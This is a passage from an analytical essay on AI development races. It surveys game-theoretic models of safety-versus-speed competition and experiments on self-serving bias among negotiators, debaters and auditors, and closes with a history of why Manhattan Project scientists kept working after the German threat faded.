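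Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the runner-up's, so the harm depends on how much the newcomer would mind losing. If its enmity were 0.125 or less, the leader could stay at 0.8, since 0.1/0.125 = 0.8. A newcomer content to see the leader win does little damage, but people who start a company because they distrust the leader are unlikely to be content with that outcome.

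The model leaves out the benefit that Amodei expects from a careful company, that rivals copy its safeguards. If better methods meant that each unit of safety slowed a team by only k instead of 1, the same derivation would give s = D/(ke). To bring the leader's safety back to 0.8 in the example, k would have to be 0.25. The newcomer would therefore have to cut the slowdown per unit of safety to a quarter for every team just to undo the harm of entering. That is a demanding standard for the race to the top, though not an impossible one, and it would be lower for a company that entered further behind.

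Enmity also helps to explain why it is so hard to infer developers' motives from their conduct. A team that wants power has a high e because a rival's victory would leave it with none. A team that fears its rival's values has a high e because it expects the rival to misuse the AI. If the two have the same e, they behave identically. The frightened team could be the more dangerous one. A company that wants money might be fairly content with a profitable second place and have an e of 0.4, while a company convinced that its rival would ruin the world has an e close to 1. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety would be 0.5 with the profit-seeking company behind it and 0.2 with the frightened one.

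### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also vary how much the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
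| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that cannot tell whether the race is close has less reason to cut corners. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and they seldom win. When everyone's capability is public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than a weak team winning. The order of the last two rows can reverse if enmity is low and skill matters little. For example, with two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if everything is public.

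Adding teams usually increases the danger, so the paper recommends encouraging teams to merge. But adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too.

The finding about information depends on special assumptions. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that revealing rivals' capabilities makes countries compete less if they learn they are far apart, and harder if they learn they are close. The paper's preliminary 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, points out that in the 2013 model even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. If luck matters more,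 cutting corners on safety improves a team's chances less, and making capabilities public is often safer than keeping them private. The draft also allows the losers' AI to cause disasters. This generally makes the race more dangerous, because losers tend to be weak teams that have cut more corners and because every team has an incentive to leave some of the safety work to others.

Teams in these models choose their safety level once. When developers can watch each other and react, they can also use information to check whether a rival has kept its word. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. If each firm sees the other's new AI models only when they are released, it can secretly break a mutual slowdown and build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. At moderate levels of danger, the slowdown therefore holds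 only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

Learning sooner what a rival has done does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, stopping is permanent and each firm suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they might both stop at once, but each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Quicker detection gives each firm less to lose by waiting, so it can prevent them from both stopping at once, though even quicker detection can make that possible again.

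Together, these results are a weak justification for secrecy among developers. Publishing exactly how close two rivals are might make them reckless, but an agreement is generally harder to sustain when they hide whether they are keeping to it.

### Races for profit

In the 2013 model, every team chooses complete safety if enmity is zero. Economists have since shown that firms can run a dangerous race even without enmity, because the prize goes to whoever is first.

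*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

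An executive in that position could sincerely warn of extinction and still spend billions on the race. He could also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support rules for the whole industry because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of either public spirit or a plan to shut out smaller rivals.

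This model is more favorable to careful developers than the 2013 one. If one firm convincingly commits to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and a government project that put safety first could have a similar effect. The newcomer in the earlier example frightened the leader because it had made no such commitment and was free to cut corners. A company that gives up that freedom is less of a threat, but one that promises caution while reserving the right to match its rivals' speed may still frighten them.

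Limiting every firm's computing power and other resources always delays AGI, but whether it makes disaster more or less likely depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few competitors, limits may reduce safety because firms with more resources can pursue both safety and speed.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the incentive to race. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A laboratory that reaches the second kind of AI early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them.

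Slowing down reduces the danger because safety researchers have more time. A laboratory in the race accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The Nr is there because each laboratory counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed creates. The rest of the formula is the reward for taking the prize from someone else. With three laboratories, Gan's figures give 0.75% for Nr and 7.5% for the prize, so a month of delay has to lower the hazard by about 8.3%. If one rule bound all the laboratories, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough, because slowing down together costs none of them its place.

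| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

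The common rule in the last row maximizes the laboratories' own combined profits and leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Even entirely selfish companies would therefore rather take almost six years than 18 months, if they could all be held to the longer schedule. This result is the clearest illustration of the incentive explanation.

It is an illustration, not a measurement. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of the prize so that three laboratories race at the speed he assumed. The model therefore cannot show that real laboratories race for the prize. Within the model, the share of the added risk that comes from competition for the prize depends on which incentive is corrected first. Removing that competition first closes about 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the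 common rule. If Gan first makes each laboratory count the full hazard of its own research, the competition accounts for only about 39%. Neither figure is the true share, because each incentive makes the other worse.

Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one careful company can do. When one of the three laboratories in his model adopts the slow pace, the others slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less than the full benefit. If the prize is small enough compared with what every laboratory keeps anyway, the others speed up when one laboratory slows a little. His most surprising result is that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

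All these models of profit-seeking firms assume that a disaster hurts everyone. *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and colleagues, instead assumes that the risk falls only on developers who ignore safety procedures. Those who follow the procedures pay a cost and move more slowly, in a race that may end soon or take many steps. The assumption about risk fits a company whose faulty product ruins its own reputation better than it fits a loss of control over AI, which would hurt careful companies as well as careless ones.

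### When rivals could agree to stop

A developer's willingness to join an agreement depends on whether it would keep racing if it were sure its rival had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, argues that an AI developer whose rival had stopped would often do better to stop too.

Let W be the value of winning with an AI that the winner can control, p the chance that whoever builds the AI loses control of it, and X the harm from the disaster that follows. If nobody builds it, each side gets 0. A side that builds alone gets (1 − p)W − pX on average, which is less than 0 when p is greater than W/(W + X). If disaster is as bad as winning is good, a side should prefer mutual restraint once the risk is above 50%. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold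 is 1%.

Above the threshold, each side still wants to build if it expects the other to, because in this model joining in doesn't change the risk and gives it an even chance of winning. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where both sides stop and one where both race. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, also called a stag hunt in game theory.

The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose to a rival, so fear of a worse rival can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That fear does affect how confident a side must be that its rival will stop before it should stop too. Suppose the risk is 20% and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, a side should stop when it is at least 44% confident that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be 62% confident. At a risk of exactly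 10%, it would need to be certain.

This separates the two motives that enmity combines. Wanting the prize raises W, so it raises the level of danger at which a developer would agree to stop. Fearing the rival only raises the confidence it needs that the rival has stopped too. A developer racing purely out of fear would have W = 0 and should accept any joint stop it could verify, however small the risk. A developer that wanted power might keep building even if it were certain that everyone else had stopped.

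But W can also include benefits to other people. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases would give up a great deal by stopping, and a commenter on the post notes that superintelligence might determine whether a particular executive dies of old age. Rejecting a verifiable stop is therefore evidence that a developer wants something from AI besides keeping it from a rival, though not necessarily power.

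The post treats the two sides as equals, while Roussel and colleagues allow one country to be ahead. Each country chooses between pausing and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause whatever the other does. If it would be less bad and they are almost level, both race. In a range between these cases, each will pause if it trusts the other to. In another case, the leader prefers to pause because it will probably win anyway, but the laggard races because this is its only chance to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency among human players.

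Other assumptions make the laggard less of a problem. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it first catches up with the leader. Whether one side's caution tempts the other therefore depends on how far behind the other side is and how much it hates losing.

Fudenberg and Koh find that greater danger can make even profit-maximizing firms cooperate. In one of their examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety research. Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and a slowdown are both stable. Above 1, a slowdown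 remains stable but permanent racing does not, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Faster safety research and more patient firms favor a slowdown.

In the middle range, identical firms with identical motives can either race or pace themselves, depending on what they expect from each other. Two companies may therefore race for years even though neither prefers it, and a company that slows down alone may lose its lead without ending the race.

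### Whether speed is in a racer's interest

Katja Grace goes further than the stag hunt in TIME, arguing that many companies may be building AI quickly even though speed is not the best move for any of them, including the most selfish. She compares them to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob. If each extra runner makes the ice much more likely to break, that person would do better to walk even if Bob runs.

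One reply is that Bob's success would still be a loss. If Bob builds an AI that nobody can control, everyone suffers, no matter who else was racing. If the AI obeys Bob, he gains the power that others wanted. A person who wants power therefore has reason to race in either case, while a person who only wants the AI to be safe could be glad that Bob succeeded, unless Bob's values are terrible.

The reply works only if joining the race adds little to the danger. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing to Bob is worth −1, and disaster is worth −9, and that the chance of disaster is 10% with one racer and 30% with two. Staying out is then worth −1.8 and joining −2.7, so even someone who badly wants to win should stay out. Joining is better only if losing is more than about 2.6 times as bad as winning is good. People who believe that a rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction will therefore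 race, but people who would merely be poorer and less important if they lost should stay out.

Models disagree about whether a worse catastrophe would deter racing, partly because they differ on whether a developer's own restraint lowers the risk. A developer that thinks its rivals will cause the disaster anyway has no reason to be deterred by it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), making the shared catastrophe worse does not change the point at which a competitor rushes to act before its rival. It only widens what the paper calls the "suicide region", in which competitors race even though they expect to lose by it. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a worse catastrophe eventually makes both sides stop.

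Grace also separates the interests of the racers from those of everyone else. Most people would hardly care whether Meta beat Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might care very much. Racing can therefore be rational for them and still be bad for the public.

### Which game the developers are in

A model's conclusions depend on the payoffs it assumes, and it cannot show that real developers have those payoffs. Nobody has measured how much Altman, Amodei or Musk would mind losing to one another, or how much each extra competitor adds to the risk. Developers may also be in several games at once. Competition for this year's customers could be a prisoner's dilemma while the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, and the same decision to release an AI model affects both.

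*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. If they also think disaster is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, then by their own estimates they should prefer a joint stop to building alone. In that case, they cannot defend racing by saying that they would have to do it whatever their rivals did. They may still be sincere when they keep going, because in a stag hunt it is reasonable to race against rivals who cannot be trusted to stop.

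The models also take a developer's beliefs as given, although those beliefs may be self-serving. In the example where disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer that puts the risk of disaster at 12% should want everyone to stop, while one that puts it at 8% should want to build even if everyone else has stopped. The available evidence is too imprecise to distinguish 8% from 12%, so a developer that would like to continue can choose the lower figure without noticing.

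## Experiments on self-interest and sincere belief

If self-interest seldom changes what people honestly believe, a developer who sincerely thinks it is the careful one probably has decent reasons for thinking so. But sincerity shows only that the developer isn't lying if self-interest often changes such beliefs.

Watching professionals at work can't show whether self-interest shaped their beliefs, because they choose their side. A lawyer who represents injured motorcyclists may have sympathized with them before earning any money from it, and someone may found an AI company because they already believe they would be careful. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people to sides at random.

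### Two sides of the same lawsuit

In one series of experiments, pairs of people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each guessed how much a real judge had awarded, with a small reward for a close guess. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and both paid legal fees for every five minutes without one. If they failed to agree, the driver paid what the judge had awarded, which was $30,560.

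The players have identical information and know it, so their guesses should be similar. In a 1993 version, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged $14,527 higher than the drivers', according to a comparison of earlier results in *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021). Pairs whose guesses were far apart were less likely to settle. But this did not prove that bias made them less likely to settle, since a stubborn person might both make an extreme guess and refuse to compromise.

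Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, dealt with this by varying when players learned their roles. Some pairs learned them before reading the testimony. Others read it and made their guesses first, then learned their roles just before negotiating. By then both groups had the same information and the same money at stake. Autor (2006) explains the reasoning in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. People find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. The gap between the two players' guesses was $25,491 wider among pairs who knew their roles from the start, and those pairs failed to settle more often.

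This suggests asking which of a developer's beliefs came before its interests. Amodei's fear of superintelligence predates his career in technology, so on that subject he resembles the people who read the testimony before they had a role. But he was already running or planning Anthropic when he formed the belief that it is a careful company, so that belief cannot have come before his interest in the company.

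Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same lawsuit to look for a remedy. They tested 49 pairs of business students, whose results counted toward their course grades. In the ordinary version, the two guesses were $21,783 apart on average and 65% of pairs settled. Among students who had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating, the guesses were $4,676 apart and 96% of pairs settled. Their instructions also told motorcyclists that judges often award less than they expect, and drivers that judges often award more, which may have moved the guesses directly. But warning people about the bias doesn't seem to be enough. In earlier research that Babcock and colleagues describe, it changed neither the size of the bias nor the number of settlements. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

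Anthropic's 2023 admission that its work on AI might bias its expectations is therefore evidence of candor, but not that the company has corrected the bias. A detailed list of reasons why Anthropic might be making the race worse would be better evidence of correction.

The original estimate of the effect was probably too high. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment and again found fewer settlements among pairs who knew their roles in advance, but the difference was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis favored the hypothesis of no effect. They still considered the replication a success, because the results were in the same direction and because players who weighed the legal arguments in their own favor accounted for the drop in settlements. The effect on guesses fell from 0.93 standard deviations to 0.39, which is still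 considerable.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found that experienced negotiators also make self-serving judgments of fairness. The study surveyed people who already had a side, and Autor points out that their answers may have been strategic.

### Debaters who come to believe their side

Schwardmann and colleagues looked for the same bias in competitive debaters. They ran experiments at four international competitions between 2019 and 2021, with 473 debaters from 58 countries. Organizers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion, on subjects such as free movement in the European Union or the regulation of big technology companies. The debaters then have 15 minutes to prepare, without doing research.

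The researchers surveyed the debaters just before they spoke and again after an hour of debate. They asked how likely it was that factual statements helpful to one side were true. They also asked which side would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, so that a debater's confidence in their own skill would not affect the answer. Accurate answers improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize. The debaters also divided money between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion.

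| Measure | Difference between the two sides before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the motion | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that the motion's supporters will win elsewhere | 5.9 points (6.9 in the online competitions) | 7.9 points (online only) |
| Donation to a charity that favors the motion, in steps on a nine-step scale | 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero | 0.20 |

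The effects on beliefs before the debate were about a quarter of a standard deviation. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth of what laboratory studies had found. But 15 minutes on an assigned side changed debaters' beliefs about facts by more than the 4.6-point difference their own politics made. Debaters could think of more opposing arguments after the debate than before it, but hearing the other side did not reliably bring the two sides' beliefs closer together. Most of the effect on factual beliefs lasted until the next day.

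Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference to the bias. Experienced debaters showed about half as much bias on the facts as others, but just as much in their confidence. The competitions' judges predicted the bias fairly well, so people in the debating world have this bias even though they know about it.

A shift of this size could matter for AI. The two sides ended up seven points apart, so each had moved by only three or four points, which is about the difference between the 12% and 8% risk estimates that can decide whether a developer wants a joint stop. But the debaters were mostly judging statements they thought were about as likely to be true as false, so the same role might move a 12% risk estimate by a larger or smaller amount.

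Debaters also got higher scores when their beliefs happened to match the side they had to argue. If the same is true of founders raising money and recruiting staff, investors and engineers will tend to choose those who believe what they say. The leaders of successful AI companies would then be mostly sincere, even if their beliefs were no better supported than anyone else's.

### Loyalty without a financial motive

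Auditors have a professional duty to resist this kind of influence. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms to judge five borderline cases. Auditors told they were working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told they were working for an outside investor. The cases were hypothetical, and nobody's income depended on the answer. The auditors had also recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, so they had unusual reasons to be strict.

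In a second experiment, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a company that independent experts valued at $14 million. Each adviser then gave the researchers a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to the experts' figure. The sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew their role had influenced them, but not by how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

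Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in bias between advisers paid a flat fee and advisers whose pay depended on their client's success. With only 56 advisers in three pay groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. Still, it suggests that critics who look only for a financial motive may overlook much of the bias. For example, an AI researcher who owns no shares in their employer could sincerely overrate its safety work out of loyalty.

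### How people behave in laboratory races

Other experiments test whether competition alone makes people race, as it must if the incentive explanation is right. In a laboratory patent race, players spend money each round to reach a finish line, and only the winner gets the prize.

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people run 470 races in pairs. In each round, a player could buy zero, one or two points of progress, and two points cost four times as much as one. If both players invested, each also gained a point from the other's research. In theory, players who are level should both spend the maximum, while a player who is two or more points behind should give up and let the leader proceed cheaply. Two players who start level at zero and follow the theory earn a combined 10.4 units of money, but they could earn 16.8 by coordinating.

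Players roughly followed the theory, investing most when they were level, less when ahead, and least when behind. Those who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Players wasted more money in races that started level than in races where someone had a head start.

An earlier experiment gave the theory less support. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested a model that predicted leaders would invest more than followers, but leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind. Tied players did invest more as they neared the finish, but investment tended to rise with progress anyway, so the close contest may not have been the cause. The two experiments' results may differ because luck affected progress in Zizzo's race, which gave followers a better reason to keep trying. AI research also involves luck, so a developer that falls somewhat behind may not give up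 as readily as Kassab and Xie's players did.

Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players were more likely to cooperate if they started out even, but stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. If AI developers behave similarly, an agreement to slow down will be hardest to keep when they think AGI is close, which is also when it would matter most.

These players were anonymous to each other and had no reason to fear a rival's values, yet they raced hardest against an equal. Competition for a prize can therefore produce a race without safety fears or a desire for power. But the experimenters gave the players little to do except compete, so the results can't show how much of the real race is due to competition.

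No one in these patent races could cause a disaster, either. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, followers spent less, whereas in the 2026 experiment on an idealized AI race, falling behind made players act less safely. The findings are compatible, because extra research costs a follower money it will probably lose, while skipping precautions may be its cheapest chance to catch up. A lagging AI company could cut both its spending and its safety work.

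### AI strategy games

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies competing to develop AI that would transform society. Each turn, they choose policies and divide their research effort, and they can keep these decisions secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports the impressions of three facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

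In the games, a race between companies generally developed. The companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams usually sided with their own country, and several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. Races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when governments imposed it, for example by nationalizing companies. Deception was common even under agreements to slow down. Still, games with good outcomes almost always involved coordination between rivals.

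Many players knew the subject well. In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and four games were for groups from AI companies. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, where people tend to be very concerned about AI risk. Knowing about the danger evidently did not prevent races. Players also promised governments safety and then neglected it, even though they had no real company to protect. This shows that the role can produce the behavior without any prior desire for power, but it does not show that real companies behave this way.

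Several things weaken the evidence from the 43 games. The facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of many moves and co-wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They completed a written record for only 17 games. One purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and its rules give each team victory conditions, so a race is partly built into the design.

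### Applying the results to developers and their critics

Most people in these experiments were students or volunteers playing for small sums. In the 1995 lawsuit experiment, each $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar. The heads of AI companies have far more at stake and have spent years in their roles, which could make their bias stronger. But they also have expert staff who can argue with them and more to lose from a mistake, which could make it weaker. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters most.

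These experiments also can't show that a particular developer holds a self-serving belief. Even in the ordinary version of the 1997 lawsuit experiment, the motorcyclist's guess was not higher than the driver's in every pair. A motorcyclist whose guess was biased might also have guessed the right amount. The judge's award showed whose guess was closer, but nobody has a comparable figure for how careful Anthropic or OpenAI is.

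The same bias can affect the industry's critics. In the debating experiment, people arguing against a motion shifted their beliefs as much as those arguing for it. A critic who has argued for years that talk of extinction is a bid for power has collected arguments for one side, and so has a safety researcher whose career depends on AI being dangerous. Critics' motives are a reason to ask whether they can state the weaknesses of their own case, but do not refute what they say.

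## The atomic and hydrogen bombs

In laboratory experiments on races, players have nothing to fear from each other except losing. Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb feared that Hitler would get one first, and said this was why they had joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program. By the end of 1944 there was good evidence that Germany had no bomb on the way. The project therefore shows what people in a real race did when their rival turned out to be weak.

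### The fear of a German bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. After scientists in Germany split the uranium atom in 1938, he came to support American research. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Franklin Roosevelt of a possible German bomb, and in October 1941 Roosevelt approved an American program. At its peak, the program took 0.4% of the country's annual output, according to *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield 2022), an essay that draws lessons for AI from the program.

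American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. The historian Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about German work. Compton assumed that German physicists were as clever and well informed as his own colleagues. Wellerstein thinks his fear was genuine but also self-serving, because Compton wanted the American program to speed up.

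By Belfield's account, Hitler decided against a bomb program in the same month. His advisers expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the same materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, also could not rule out that a chain reaction would ignite the atmosphere. German scientists carried on with a small reactor project. Compton was right that they understood the possibilities, but wrong to infer from this what Germany would do. They judged a bomb to be harder and riskier than the Americans did.

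### What the Allies learned, and when

The project's secrecy made this mistake harder to correct. Military intelligence officers could not look for signs of a German bomb because nobody was allowed to tell them about atomic energy, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014). In late 1943 the army created a mission, code-named Alsos, to follow the advancing troops and question scientists. American planners assumed that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb, with the full capacity of German industry behind them, until they had positive evidence otherwise. Many thought Germany might be two years ahead.

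The evidence against this built up slowly. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while there was a definite possibility that it was wrong. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that America was probably in a race with the enemy, and in June he told some of them that it had been in one. In November Alsos reached the University of Strasbourg, where its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found a trove of papers, including correspondence with Heisenberg, as HistoryNet describes. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the spring of 1945, when Alsos captured the German scientists and about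 1,100 tons of uranium ore.

Some caution was justified, since a mistake could have let Germany destroy London. But under Groves's standard, hardly anything short of occupying Germany could have ended the race. Wellerstein observes that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, because the prospect of a German bomb was so unacceptable that it could justify almost anything.

The project's leaders were preparing for rivalry with the Soviet Union, still an ally, before Germany was defeated. From February 1945, Alsos also worked to keep German scientists and nuclear materials out of Soviet hands. One important plant, north of Berlin, lay in the planned Soviet occupation zone, where American troops could not reach it first. At Groves's request, 612 bombers destroyed it on March 15.

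### The scientist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked with the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. He had taken months to justify this to himself. *Leaving the Manhattan Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes his reasoning that only an Allied bomb could stop Germany from using one, and that the Allies would never use theirs. The Allies needed a bomb to deter Germany, but they did not need to be the first to have one.

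In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat recalls Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. He could also see how much money and labor the Americans needed, and doubted that Germany could match it during the war. But he stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut, according to an account quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* (1989), he says that James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him in October that intelligence showed the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat decided to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

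When he decided to leave, security officers accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He disproved the details, but they still forbade him to tell anyone his reason for going. Instead he told colleagues he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. That was also true, so his motives may have been mixed.

Anyone at Los Alamos could compare the size of the American effort with Germany's resources, but Rotblat says that Chadwick gave him intelligence other people did not have. A commenter on Belfield's essay is therefore only partly right that everyone there had the information that made Rotblat leave. This makes his colleagues' decision to stay through the winter weaker evidence about their motives than what they did after Germany's surrender on May 8, 1945, when nobody could still fear a German bomb.

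### Why the others stayed

Scientists at Los Alamos began working six-day weeks shortly after American intelligence learned that the German bomb project had failed, according to the documentary *The Day After Trinity*. Frank Oppenheimer, a physicist and the brother of the laboratory's director, Robert, recalls in the film that most of the enthusiasm for the bomb came from hatred of fascism. Yet nobody slowed down when Germany surrendered, he says, because "the machinery had caught us in its trap". Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, said in 1981 that it had never occurred to him to reconsider.

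Robert Wilson, who led a group there, says in the film that he cannot understand why he didn't leave and that he knew of nobody who had left. The order that silenced Rotblat may have helped keep the idea of leaving from spreading.

Rotblat asked other scientists why they had stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether the calculations were right. Others thought that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. He published this 40 years later, as the one who had left, so he may have judged his colleagues harshly. But a letter from July 1945 supports his point about curiosity. In *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request* (Teller,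 1945), the physicist Edward Teller refused Szilard's request to sign a petition. He told Szilard that he had worked on the bomb "because the problems interested me", and that a sense of duty could not have made him do it against his inclinations.

Wilson did at least ask whether to continue. He held a meeting on how the bomb would affect civilization, and between 30 and 50 people came. Robert Oppenheimer, who had tried to talk him out of holding it, argued that the world should know about the bomb while the United Nations was taking shape. This persuaded the scientists to go back and work as hard as they could. But they kept working even after delegates signed the United Nations charter on June 26, which was 20 days before the first test.

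The war with Japan was a much stronger reason to continue. People were dying every day, and a bomb that ended the war could save lives even if no other country was trying to build one. But many scientists had joined the project to deter an attack, and now they were preparing one on a country without nuclear weapons. *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019) quotes Wilson as saying that he thought they were fighting the Nazis, "not the Japanese particularly".

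Competition does not explain why work on the bomb continued, since neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious nuclear program during the war. Groves's plans for the Soviets fit the power explanation, although the power would belong to the United States and not to him. Neither explanation fits Wilson or Feynman very well. They joined out of fear and stayed because they were absorbed in a hard problem with brilliant colleagues. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who did not work on the wartime bomb, says in the second part of *The Day After Trinity* that nuclear weapons have an irresistible "glitter" for scientists and give them an illusion of limitless power. AI researchers could likewise join a company because they sincerely fear its rivals, and similar attractions could keep them there after the fear has gone.

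### The Szilard petition

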